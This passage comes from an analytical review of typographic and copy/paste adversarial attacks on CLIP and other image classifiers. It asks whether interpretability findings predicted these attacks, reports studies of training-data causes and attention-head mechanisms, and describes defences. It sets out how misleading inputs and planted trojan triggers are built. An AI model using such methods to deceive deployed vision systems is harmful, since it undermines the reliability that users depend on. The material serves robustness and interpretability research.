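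The claim becomes much harder to refute, and much less informative, if its defenders can look for multimodal neurons after finding that a model is vulnerable. Goh and colleagues thought that earlier models might contain some that nobody had noticed. A determined search through a layer of thousands of neurons would probably find a few that respond to both a word and a picture of what it names. Popper's objection to hypotheses introduced only to rescue a theory would then apply. To keep the claim open to refutation, someone would have to decide how many such neurons a model must have, and how strongly they must respond, before testing it with labels. Later researchers did not set such a threshold, but they have looked for the parts of CLIP through which writing affects its answers, and their work still bears on the claim.

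OpenAI gives both explanations in its post. It first attributes the piggy bank result to "forcing the finance neuron to fire", and a little later attributes the success of handwritten labels to CLIP's ability to read text robustly. The explanations are compatible, since CLIP has to use some neurons to read. But they support different predictions about other models, and the second doesn't require looking inside the network.

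### The case for calling it a prediction

In an 80,000 Hours interview a few weeks after the article appeared, Olah gave the best defence of the neuron work's role. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the apple with the iPod note raised a serious concern about reliability. Olah thought some people were overestimating it as a safety problem, and said he wouldn't be surprised if there were a fairly easy solution. He considered it important because people who study the inside of networks can easily fool themselves, and turning a finding into "a concrete prediction about how a system will behave" gives them much more confidence. This describes the dollar-sign attack better than the iPod label Wiblin asked about.

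Some of the record supports him. According to the notes, Voss's role was "confirming that the attacks were indeed real", which implies that someone had proposed the idea before the systematic tests. Those tests could have failed to confirm the idea, and for nearly two thirds of the images with dollar signs on them, the classification did not change to "piggy bank".

The danger that Hitchcock and Sober describe is also small in this case. If the team chose its texts by looking at the same 1,000 images on which it reported the success rates, those rates would be slightly too high. But with 1,000 images, the standard error of the 62.2% success rate for "shark" is only about 1.5 percentage points, so selecting the luckiest texts could account for a few points but not for an effect of this size. The attack is real whether or not it was predicted, and doubts about prediction affect only how much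 the neurons contributed to its discovery.

On Keynes's view, the missing date matters less than it seems to. A hypothesis gets its credibility before the test from an independent reason to believe it, and the finance neuron provided one for dollar signs. The neuron responds to both piggy banks and "$", whether or not anyone had written the symbol on a picture of a dog. Someone who accepts this argument can grant that the team knew CLIP could read, and had even seen labels change its answers, and still think the neurons gave a separate reason to expect this particular result.

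Olah's other remarks in the interview suggest that examining neurons is useful, apart from any predictions, because it turns up possibilities that nobody had thought to test. He warned against guessing what a network contains and then looking for it. He estimated that about 5% of the last layer of CLIP deals with geography, and said he would not have guessed this "in a hundred years". When Wiblin asked whether the work had ever helped people anticipate and prevent a failure, Olah said there were examples of catching things one might worry about, but he didn't know of any that had led to an improved system.

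The dollar signs fit this description well. From the finance neuron, the team got a specific text to try, a specific wrong answer to expect and an experiment that could contradict them. The experiment partly supported their expectation. An explanation invented after the apple became famous would not have given them these things. Still, this was not a full advance prediction, because there is no dated forecast, no count of the failures and no measure of how well a person could have guessed the result.

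## Other attacks worked out from a model's internal parts

The dollar signs on the dog are one example of a wider practice in which researchers study what an internal part of a vision model responds to, work out an input that should mislead the model, and test it. The input need not contain writing. Usually the attacker pastes one ordinary photograph into another, such as a baseball into a picture of a whale. This is called a copy/paste attack.

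Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, regards these attacks as a serious test of the tools people use to look inside networks. He lists three ways to show that such a tool is useful: use it to predict how the network will handle new inputs, to control the network's behaviour by editing its parameters, or to replace the network with a simpler program that does the same job. Designing attacks falls under prediction. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) argue that it is easier to come up with an interpretation than to show that it leads to a useful understanding. Someone who has misread a neuron will usually paste in a picture that has no effect, so a successful attack is some evidence that they read the neuron correctly. The strength of that evidence depends, as it did for CLIP, on whether the prediction came first, whether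 the researchers counted their failures, and what they compared the attack with.

### A baseball and a whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of these studies, came out two years before the CLIP neuron article. Three of its authors, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah, later co-wrote that article. The 2019 study examined Inception v1, the older image classifier. The team ran a million ImageNet pictures through it and recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position in each picture. A program then arranged these million vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The team divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, used feature visualization to draw a picture of each average, and estimated which classes each average supports. The resulting atlas shows common combinations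 of neurons, which the team thought were more informative than single neurons.

"Activation Atlas" looked for attacks by comparing two similar classes and finding cells in the atlas that favoured one of them for an odd reason. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the model's answer to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball changed it to "baseball".

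They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 pictures of the class it was meant to disguise. The patches produced the intended wrong answer for about 40% of the pictures, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each picture. The team also tested patches of random noise, to check that the attack didn't work just by covering part of the object.

This test is better than the one for CLIP's dollar signs in that it has a control, but the control is weak. Noise doesn't resemble any object, so comparing a baseball with it can't show whether the baseball works better than another round object chosen without the atlas. Carter and colleagues took their ideas from the atlas before trying them, and they write that the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them. They admit that some pairs of classes yielded no patches and that some cells suggested patches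 with little or no effect, but they don't count these failures.

Their account also suggests a way to predict how strong an attack will be, which the CLIP study lacked. Adding noodles changed the model's label from frying pan to wok less reliably than adding a baseball changed it from whale to shark, and the cells that looked like noodles lay nearer the middle of the map, where the two classes differ less. The team offered this explanation after seeing the result, but they could have ranked all ten patches by map position beforehand and checked the ranking against the success rates.

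### An igloo in a corridor

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) worked with single neurons and made the step from neuron to description automatic. Their network, a ResNet-18, classifies scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They had a collection of pictures in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, where 1,105 different concepts appear. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they picked out the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%. A program then searched for the formula, built from concepts with AND, OR and NOT, that best matched those pixels. If $M_n$ is the set of pixels where neuron $n$ is highly active and $C$ the set that a formula covers, the score is

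$$\mathrm{IoU}(n,C)=\frac{|M_n\cap C|}{|M_n\cup C|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, apart from football fields. In a random sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 31% responded to unrelated things.

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), who survey more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*, treat such neurons as a hazard because people are more likely to misdescribe them and attackers can exploit them. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons that had a large weight towards a scene and whose formula included something out of place in it. One neuron that counted towards "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified it as "clean room". Another neuron counted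 towards "swimming hole" and responded to water that isn't blue. When they coloured the water blue, the classification changed to "grotto".

Mu and Andreas also showed the altered pictures to three other networks trained on the same photographs. The blue water misled many of them, but the igloo did not. They infer that the blue water result reflects a bias in the training photographs and the igloo result reflects a quirk of the network they had examined. The igloo is therefore better evidence for the neuron's role. Someone who had never looked inside the network could have noticed that grottoes in the training photographs tend to have blue water, but would have had little reason to think of an igloo.

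In both cases, Mu and Andreas used the description of the neuron to design the picture, so the description came before the attack. But they present only a handful of examples, give no success rate over many pictures, and don't compare the igloo with pasted objects chosen without the formulas. They did vary the size and position of the pasted pictures. If the pasted picture was too small, the model kept its original answer. Otherwise the igloo worked quite reliably, but an attack meant to change the answer from street to fire escape was less reliable.

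### A traffic light and a bee

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues start from the network's output. A program adjusts the activations inside an image generator until it draws a patch, covering a sixteenth of the picture, that makes the network classify pictures of one class as another wherever the patch is placed. People can often describe what these patches look like, but the features they notice may not be the ones that mislead the network. So the team looked for real objects that resembled the patches and pasted photographs of those objects into pictures.

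Patches that made the model mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, which suggested trying a traffic light. In one picture of a bee, adding a traffic light changed the answer from bee, at 55% confidence, to fly, at 97%. The researchers used the same method to find that a blue object could make the model label an Indian elephant as an African one. They describe four attacks of this sort, and for three of them they limited themselves to trying ten photographs. This limit is useful because it shows roughly how much the search could have depended on luck. The reported results are less informative, since for each attack they cover only the six pictures, out of 50, on which confidence in the target rose most. The researchers call this evaluation a proof of concept.

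For comparison, they generated pictures that strongly activate the network's output for each class, a method based on the activation atlas study. They found little sign of traffic lights in the fly pictures and no extra blue in the African elephant ones. The comparison was informal, with no outside judges. It suggests that their patches reveal what makes the network misclassify a bee in particular, which the simpler method misses. But the patch method uses the network's neurons only as steps in a calculation, so its successes are little evidence of whether anyone has understood a given neuron.

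A year later, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program makes ten synthetic patches for an attack and records the activations they cause in the network's penultimate layer. It then searches 265,457 ordinary pictures for the 300 with the most similar activations, excluding any for which the target is among the network's ten best guesses. It tries these on 50 images of the original class and keeps the ten that work best. The program found working versions of all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the team knew of, including three from the activation atlas study.

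They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five it was most often confused with. Of the 50,000 pictures the program chose, 6.9% changed the network's answer to the target class at least half the time. As a control, the team cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and put them through the same screening, and 10.4% of these met the same threshold. This is a demanding comparison because the control patches contain real evidence for the target, while the program had thrown out pictures that looked like the target to the network.

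The attacks almost never worked when the classes were unrelated. The team tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related objects, and only one of 1,000 pasted pictures succeeded at least half the time. When Goh and colleagues added the word "trash" to ImageNet pictures, the attack worked on nearly all of them, though most had nothing to do with waste. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a written word seems able to move CLIP to an unrelated class, which a pasted photograph rarely does to an ordinary classifier.

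### Attack images in bulk

Gandelsman and colleagues came closest to making the comparison that the CLIP study lacked. They used the neurons of a CLIP model whose image encoder is a transformer to generate misleading pictures automatically. These pictures rely on objects and scenery, not on lettering.

The method starts from their finding that each neuron pushes the image vector roughly along one direction, $r_n$. A program approximates that direction as a sum of a limited number of word vectors,

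$$r_n\approx\sum_j \gamma_{j,n}\,t_j$$

where $t_j$ is CLIP's text vector for word $j$, taken from a list of 30,000 common English words, and most of the weights $\gamma_{j,n}$ are zero. Suppose the attacker wants pictures of class $a$, say a dog, to come out as class $b$, a deer. The difference between the two text vectors, $v=t_b-t_a$, points from the right answer to the wrong one. The program selects the 100 neurons whose directions line up most closely with $v$, whether they point along it or against it, and gives every word a score:

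$$w_j=\sum_{n\in N}\gamma_{j,n}\,(v\cdot r_n)$$

Here $N$ is the set of selected neurons. A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that matter for the choice between $a$ and $b$. Some of these words are related to the target, and the program removes the target's synonyms. Others score highly only because one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

A language model receives the 25 highest-scoring words and writes short descriptions of scenes that contain the true class and as many of the words as possible, but not the target. The team drops any description that mentions the target, picks ten of the rest at random, and has an image generator draw ten pictures of each. They remove by hand any picture that lacks the true class or shows the target. CLIP then chooses between the two classes. The team ran the whole procedure three times for each pair. These are the average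 numbers of pictures, out of 100, that fooled CLIP:

| True class → target | Selected neurons | Same method, indirect effects | Words near the target, no neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

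The column for random neurons shows how often the procedure fools CLIP by accident. The column for words near the target is the more important comparison here, because it stands in for a person who knows the class names but has never looked at a neuron. It uses the words whose text vectors lie closest to $v$. Averaged over the five pairs, these words fooled CLIP 2.1% of the time and the neurons fooled it 9.7% of the time, so the neurons contributed something that the class names did not. "Indirect effects" are the changes in the output when someone alters a neuron's activation, which other neurons partly make up for. Descriptions derived from them did no better than the word list, at 2.0%.

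The gap is far larger than the variation between runs for dog and deer, but about the same size as that variation for horse and automobile and for bird and frog. The table covers five of the 90 possible ordered pairs of the ten classes. Choosing a target also limits CLIP to two answers, which makes the test easier to pass than one with 1,000 classes.

On average, about nine in ten pictures did not fool CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the language model and the image generator, which can leave out the elements meant to mislead CLIP. Neurons may also suppress one another, so that a picture containing the right object does not activate the neuron the attack relied on. The description of the neurons could therefore be correct even though the success rate is low. The researchers suggest using the procedure to compare interpretability methods, because it takes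 few resources and better understanding should produce better attacks.

### Features in place of neurons

Since 2025, much of this work has moved from neurons to features learned by sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses these features to generate hypotheses and requires that explanations of a vision model be testable in controlled experiments. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses such features to defend CLIP against typographic attacks.

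*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) included the kind of control that Mu and Andreas left out. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the activations of a network that identifies aircraft, then blurred the parts of each picture associated with selected features. This reduced the network's evidence for its answer more than blurring random parts did, especially when they also blurred the surrounding area. Single features were not always decisive alone. The result supports the claim that the features matter, but predicting that blurring will weaken an answer is less risky than predicting that a particular object will produce a particular wrong answer.

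*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) works in the reverse direction, starting with pixel attacks on a CLIP model and studying which of 49,152 learned features they change. The analysis may explain why the attacks work, but the attacks already existed, so it is accommodation in the sense used for CLIP's neurons.

### What a successful attack leaves open

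An attack can succeed even if the description behind it leaves out most of what a neuron does. Mu and Andreas's igloo attack worked even though their formulas of up to ten concepts had an average overlap of only 0.099 with the neurons they described, compared with 0.059 for single concepts. An overlap of 0.099 means that the pixels shared by neuron and formula came to about a tenth of the pixels that either of them covered. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that these formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and they extend the method to lower ones.

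The success of an attack also doesn't show that it worked for the reason its designer had in mind. The baseball may have misled Inception v1 because of its stitching, as Carter and colleagues thought, or because of its shape or white leather. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against relying too heavily on neuron descriptions as proof of what causes a network's decisions, and against concluding that a network lacks a bias because no description mentions it. A successful attack is good evidence that a description captures something the network uses, but much weaker evidence that the description would help anyone predict the next failure.

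To test that, researchers need a network whose flaws they already know. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built one for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by retraining an image classifier to contain 12 trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, a smiley emoji made it answer "bullfrog", and it tended to label pictures containing a fork "cicada". The team used nine methods to generate or find pictures that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

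No single method let people find the trigger more than half the time on average. Pictures of inner neurons did worse than pictures generated directly from the output for the wrong answer, even though the team had chosen the ten inner neurons that most raised that answer's score. Casper and colleagues think that networks usually recognise a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the neurons they visualised responded to unrelated things. They also caution that planted associations tend to be strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. For the inner neurons, the volunteers had only synthetic pictures, while Goh and colleagues could also consult real photographs and rendered words, which nearly reveal the attack for a neuron that responds to "$$$".

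## What causes the vulnerability

Since 2021, researchers have offered three explanations for why a written word can change CLIP's answer: the image encoder contains multimodal neurons, a few attention heads carry writing into the image vector, and the training data rewarded CLIP for reading. All three can be true because they explain different things. The data would explain why the network learned to read, the heads how writing reaches the image vector, and the neurons why a word moves that vector towards the thing it names. Even if the neurons suggested the attack, they may not be the reason it works.

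An experiment can test each explanation. If the training data are responsible, a model trained on pictures without writing should mostly ignore a false label. If particular attention heads produce the effect, switching them off should restore the right answers. If multimodal neurons produce it, holding those neurons at their values for the unlabelled picture should also restore the right answers. Researchers have since run the experiments on data and on heads, but Goh and colleagues did not report the one on neurons.

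### Captions that repeat the writing

OpenAI did not release the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, so researchers have studied LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) used software to find and read the writing in the whole collection. They found writing in 54.6% of the images, including book covers, posters, advertisements and slides. About 15% of all caption words also appear in the accompanying image, or about 30% counting near matches, which allow for words the software misread.

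Lin and colleagues call a caption that shares at least one word with the writing in its picture a "parrot caption". By their counts, 61% of the images with writing have one, and these images make up a third of the whole collection. Their introduction gives a figure of over 90%, which the counts don't support. Such captions make it easy for CLIP to lower its training loss. If a poster's caption repeats its title, matching the letters is enough to pick that caption out of a batch, whatever the poster depicts.

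To find out how much CLIP's matching depends on writing, they erased it from the images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas of the same shapes taken from other images, which usually missed the writing. These are the mean similarities between image and caption, using one of OpenAI's own CLIP models:

| Image | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| No writing in the original | 0.322 |
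| With writing, unaltered | 0.336 |
| With writing, other areas erased | 0.326 |
| All writing erased | 0.297 |
| Only words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |

Erasing all the writing in the images lowered their similarity to their captions by 0.029 more than the control did. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so a drop of that size divides a caption's odds against a caption with unchanged similarity by about 17. Erasing only the words shared with the caption lowered similarity nearly as much, so most of the drop comes from those words. But some images matched their captions better after the erasure, for example when the writing was a watermark or a name on a bag.

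LAION-2B is an imperfect stand-in for OpenAI's data because its creators used OpenAI's CLIP to filter it, discarding pairs whose similarity fell below 0.28. A model that favours matching letters will keep many pairs in which the caption repeats text from the image. Conceptual 12M was filtered by rules, without CLIP, yet 37% of its images contain writing and about 17% of its caption words appear in the image, counting near matches. So parrot captions are already common on the web, and filtering with CLIP probably raises their share.

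Models that train on LAION-2B may therefore inherit CLIP's sensitivity to writing and strengthen it. In one test, a model from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, matched images of single words to the same words as text more closely than OpenAI's model did, with a mean similarity of 0.368 compared with 0.317. In a separate test of attacks with false class names, though, a LAION-trained model lost 38 percentage points of accuracy, about the same as the 37 points that OpenAI's model of the same size lost.

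### Training on selected pictures

These measurements describe the data and a finished model. To show that the data produce the sensitivity, someone has to change the data and train again. Lin and colleagues did this with small samples of LAION-2B, using both a transformer and a ResNet-50, the convolutional network that RN50x4 enlarges. Here is the zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after training on 12 million pairs:

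| Training images | ResNet-50 | Transformer (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Only images without writing | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with writing | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The models trained only on images with writing were the best at matching images of words to the same words as text, but much worse at recognising objects. The damage came from captions that repeated the writing, because the network then learned to read instead of learning to recognise objects. The ResNet-50 reached 19.3% accuracy when trained on three million images that contained writing but whose captions repeated none of it, close to the 20.4% it reached when trained on a random sample of that size. Accuracy fell to 1.2% when at least 80% of the caption's words appeared in the image.

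They also trained a larger model on 107 million pairs, after removing every image in which their program found writing. The similarity it gave between an image of a word and the word as text was only 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model. A model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from a different collection scored 0.268, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the whole difference. The filtered model was less accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's, at 52.6% against 63.3%, though it had about a quarter as much training data.

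Lin and colleagues tested reading mostly on isolated words, but in *Less is More* (2023), Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested whether a label on a dog changes the model's answer. They started with 1.1 billion image-text pairs, found writing in about 40% of the images, and made four training sets: all the pairs, a random 0.7 billion, the roughly 0.7 billion without writing, and all the pairs with the writing blurred. They trained one model on each set, with the same architecture, batch size and number of steps.

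The researchers labeled each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with the written name of a class that CLIP tends to confuse with the correct one. They chose these names using OpenAI's model, so they did not tailor the attack to their own models.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | With a false class name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.4% | 31.7% |
| Trained on all pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
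| Trained on a random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| Trained with writing blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| Trained only on images without writing | 70.8% | 68.8% |

False names lowered the filtered model's accuracy by two percentage points and that of the other unblurred models by more than 30. The random sample is the important control because it has the same number of pairs as the filtered set, and the model trained on it was as vulnerable as the one trained on all the data. The result also held for a larger transformer, which scored 74.6% under attack with filtered training and 41.5% without it.

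Blurring helped much less than filtering, which is surprising if all that matters is whether the model can see the letters. Cao and colleagues don't settle why. One possible reason is that their detector sometimes misses words. If it finds nine of the ten words on a poster, filtering removes the whole poster, but blurring leaves the tenth word legible, and the caption may repeat that word.

This experiment is the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because the models it compares differ in little besides their training images, and filtering those images removed nearly all of the effect. It shows that CLIP becomes vulnerable by learning to read from its training images. But the filtered model probably can't read, as Cao and colleagues concede, so we still don't know whether a model could read well and resist labels. The experiment also used only class names as attack texts, so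 it's unknown whether the filtered model would resist "trash" or dollar signs, though a model that can't read presumably would.

Filtering out training images that contain writing involves a tradeoff, because being able to read is useful. Lin and colleagues trained versions of BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on three million image-text pairs each. The version trained only on images with writing was 19.1% accurate on questions that require reading, compared with 13.7% for the version trained on images without writing. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures was lower, at 68.9% compared with 71.2%.

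### The heads that carry the writing

Most later CLIP models use a transformer as their image encoder. It cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. An additional token, the class token, becomes the image vector after the last layer. In every layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each adding a weighted average of information from the patches to the class token. A written word can therefore change a zero-shot answer only if some head moves information from the word's patches to the class token, directly or through other patches.

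*Dyslexify* first examines at what depth information about written words appears in CLIP's class token. The researchers wrote a wrong class name on each picture in a 100-class subset of ImageNet and trained two linear probes on the class token after every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written class. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network, and by the last layer the probe identified the written class correctly more than 99% of the time. The same was true of all five OpenCLIP models they tested, including one with over a billion parameters.

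To find the heads responsible, they took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text along the bottom. For each head $h$ they measured how much of the class token's attention to the picture falls on the text:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{text}}A_{h,p}(x)}{\sum_{p}A_{h,p}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the photographs and $A_{h,p}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $p$. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

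Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that favours the bottom of every picture would also score highly. The researchers therefore looked more closely at the highest-scoring head in the smallest model. Its total attention to the picture was higher for a picture with added text than for one without it 89% of the time. Some ordinary pictures also produced high values, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags, so this head responds to writing wherever it is in the picture.

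A high score shows where a head attends but not whether it affects the answer. The researchers therefore went down the ranking and switched off one head at a time, setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving the patches unchanged. They kept a head switched off if doing so improved accuracy on pictures with false text. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had dropped by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The selected heads make up between 4.5% and 10.1% of the total.

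They also turned the effect up and down. In each selected head, the class token divides its attention between itself and the patches. If $\alpha$ is the share it gives to itself and $a_p$ is its original weight for patch $p$, the new weight is

$$a'_p=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_p}{\sum_{q}a_q}$$

where $q$ runs over all the patches. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them. Since the researchers changed nothing but the attention in those heads, the heads must carry at least part of the effect.

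We can work out how large this part is from the accuracies in *Dyslexify* for the 100-class test. The last column comes from a much simpler defence, in which a program finds the writing in the picture and blurs it before the picture is given to CLIP.

| Model | Heads switched off | Clean | False text | False text, heads off | False text, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
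| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off the selected heads recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the false text. Blurring recovered between 79% and 90%, and full recovery was not expected because both the text and the blur hide part of the picture. For most of the models, the selected heads therefore account for most of the recoverable loss. The exception is ViT-g, where much of the text's effect must come through other parts of the model.

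The procedure selected heads whose removal helps on typed text, so part of any improvement on typed text comes from the selection itself. Photographs of real objects with handwritten notes are a fairer test. The largest such set has 1,000 photographs, and accuracy on it rose by 12 to 17 percentage points.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually fell by less than one point, and at most by 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. But the models lost much of their ability to read. When they had to choose which word from a short list appeared in a photograph, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the larger models lost between 12 and 30 points. This loss is good evidence that the heads do what the researchers think they do, and a reason not to use these models for anything that involves reading.

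### Other ways of finding the heads

Two papers from the University of Virginia in 2026 reach the heads by different methods. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, object that attention alone doesn't reveal what a head takes from a patch. They pick random directions in the space of a head's output and calculate, for each patch $j$, how much more strongly the output would point in that direction if the class token attended slightly more to that patch:

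$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$ before the softmax, $A_j$ is the resulting weight, $V_j$ is the amount of the chosen direction that the patch would supply, and $F$ is the weighted average of these amounts over the whole picture. The result is positive for patches that supply more than the average. Heads whose positive values lie mainly on added text are suspected of causing the vulnerability. The search needs 1,280 unlabelled images and takes less than a minute.

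On the 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, suppressing these heads raised ViT-H's accuracy from 53.4% to 76.2%. The model gave the written word as its answer for 14.4% of the photographs, down from 42.0%. When the researchers varied how strictly they selected heads, accuracy was 76.3% with 15 heads suppressed, 75.9% with 24, and 66.5% with only four. Suppressing four heads therefore produced more than half of the gain.

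Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, study what the heads represent by training a kind of sparse autoencoder with a separate part for each head. Some heads have mostly features for objects, such as mallards or film cameras, and the pictures that activate each feature look alike. Other heads have features whose pictures share only similar lettering, such as the words "Tamron" and "Tabor".

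This difference gives a second way to find reading heads, without adding text. The researchers measure the average similarity of the pictures that activate a feature, and take a low value as a sign that the head reads. They use CLIP itself to measure similarity, which is a little awkward because writing in the pictures also affects CLIP's similarity scores. Even so, in the last fifth of the network's layers, this measure agrees closely with the one based on added text.

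Suppressing the heads found by the similarity measure raised average accuracy across five models from 46–55% to 70–82% on three sets of real photographs, and lowered it by one point on pictures without text. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text kept most of the gain and reduced the loss to 0.2 points. So these heads contribute little to recognising objects in pictures without text.

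The three searches led to the same conclusion about what the heads do but not about exactly which heads matter. The two Virginia papers searched only the last fifth of the layers, whereas *Dyslexify*'s highest-scoring head in ViT-B lies halfway through the network. Both approaches defend ViT-B about equally well. Information about the writing in an image apparently passes through several stages on its way to the image vector and can be interrupted at more than one of them, so the vulnerability shouldn't be attributed to a single set of heads.

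The reading heads matter mostly because CLIP's answer depends only on the class token. Many chat models use CLIP-like image encoders but take in all patch tokens, so information about writing in the image can reach the language model without going through the class token. When Liu and colleagues switched off reading heads in the encoders of seven chat models, accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by 0 to 1.7 points on average.

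### Features and neurons

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for writing in CLIP's activations without dividing them by head. In 2025, Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues applied them to the outputs of entire CLIP layers. *Dyslexify* and the Virginia papers cite this work, and the Virginia papers' search for text-dependent heads builds on it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* trained autoencoders on every layer of a small CLIP transformer, picked out features that respond to pictures with writing, and suppressed them. This improved classification under attack, and worked best in the middle layers.

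They report better results than earlier defences, though the November paper by Liu and colleagues found their defence about as effective as the learned token that Azuma and Matsui place before class names. Their comparison of features and neurons is more useful for explaining the cause. They took a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features in one late layer, raised each as far as it would go, and counted how many words in a list of 5,000 they could push CLIP towards. They could do this for about 50 words using neurons and about 550 using features. Some of the gap arises because the autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons. But the result also fits Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that single neurons in CLIP's transformers mostly respond to several unrelated things.

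None of this evidence tests Goh and colleagues' multimodal neurons, which are supposed to respond both to a thing and to its written name. The suppressed features respond to pictures with writing in them, but they may not respond to the things the writing names.

OpenAI's explanation of the piggy bank misclassification, that text forces the finance neuron to fire, still rests on the 2021 evidence. In RN50x4, the effect of any label has to pass through the last convolutional layer, so the explanation needs evidence that the few neurons there that respond to both money and piggy banks account for most of that effect.

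Someone could test whether the attack works through the finance neuron by writing dollar signs on the 1,000 test images again and, before the pooling step, resetting the neuron to the value it had without them. If the 36.4% success rate dropped to nearly zero, the attack would depend on that neuron. If the rate barely changed, the attack would work through other neurons, perhaps including ones that respond to lettering of any kind. Resetting a randomly chosen neuron would serve as a control.

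### A convolutional model and its successors

The 2021 study covered the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, while nearly all the later work on mechanism covers transformers. The attention heads described in *Dyslexify* have no close counterpart in RN50x4. Its convolutional layers have no class token or attention, and text in an image reaches the last layer's neurons through the same filters as everything else. The pooling step does have several attention heads, and one could measure how much of their attention falls on a label, as *Dyslexify* did for transformers. The papers on reading heads don't include this measurement for the pooling step.

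At first sight, the transformer results seem to conflict with the 2021 account, because they find that writing and objects arrive through different heads, while a multimodal neuron combines them in one unit. The two descriptions are compatible if the combination happens late. A transformer's class token is a running sum of what each layer adds to it. Leaving aside what the other parts of the network add, the match between the image and a class description $t$ is roughly

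$$u\cdot t\approx\sum_{h\in R}c_h\cdot t+\sum_{h\notin R}c_h\cdot t$$

where $R$ is the set of reading heads and $c_h$ is what head $h$ contributes to the image vector. The word "goose" on a picture of a cat raises the first sum for the class "goose". A real goose raises the second. The class with the highest total wins, and the total doesn't record which sum it came from.

If a CLIP transformer adds up separate contributions to the image vector, it can confuse the written word "goose" with a picture of a goose even if the two activate no common neuron, as long as they push the vector in similar directions. CLIP's training encourages this because people use the word "goose" to caption both. Multimodal neurons, which RN50x4 uses, would then be only one way for a network to confuse a word with a thing. This is a guess about transformers that fits the published results. Checking it would require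 looking for neurons or features that respond to both the word and the object, then removing them while leaving the text-reading attention heads active.

The explanation based on training data doesn't depend on the architecture. Lin and colleagues found that both the ResNet-50 and the transformer read isolated words better and recognised objects worse when trained on captions that repeated the writing in the images.

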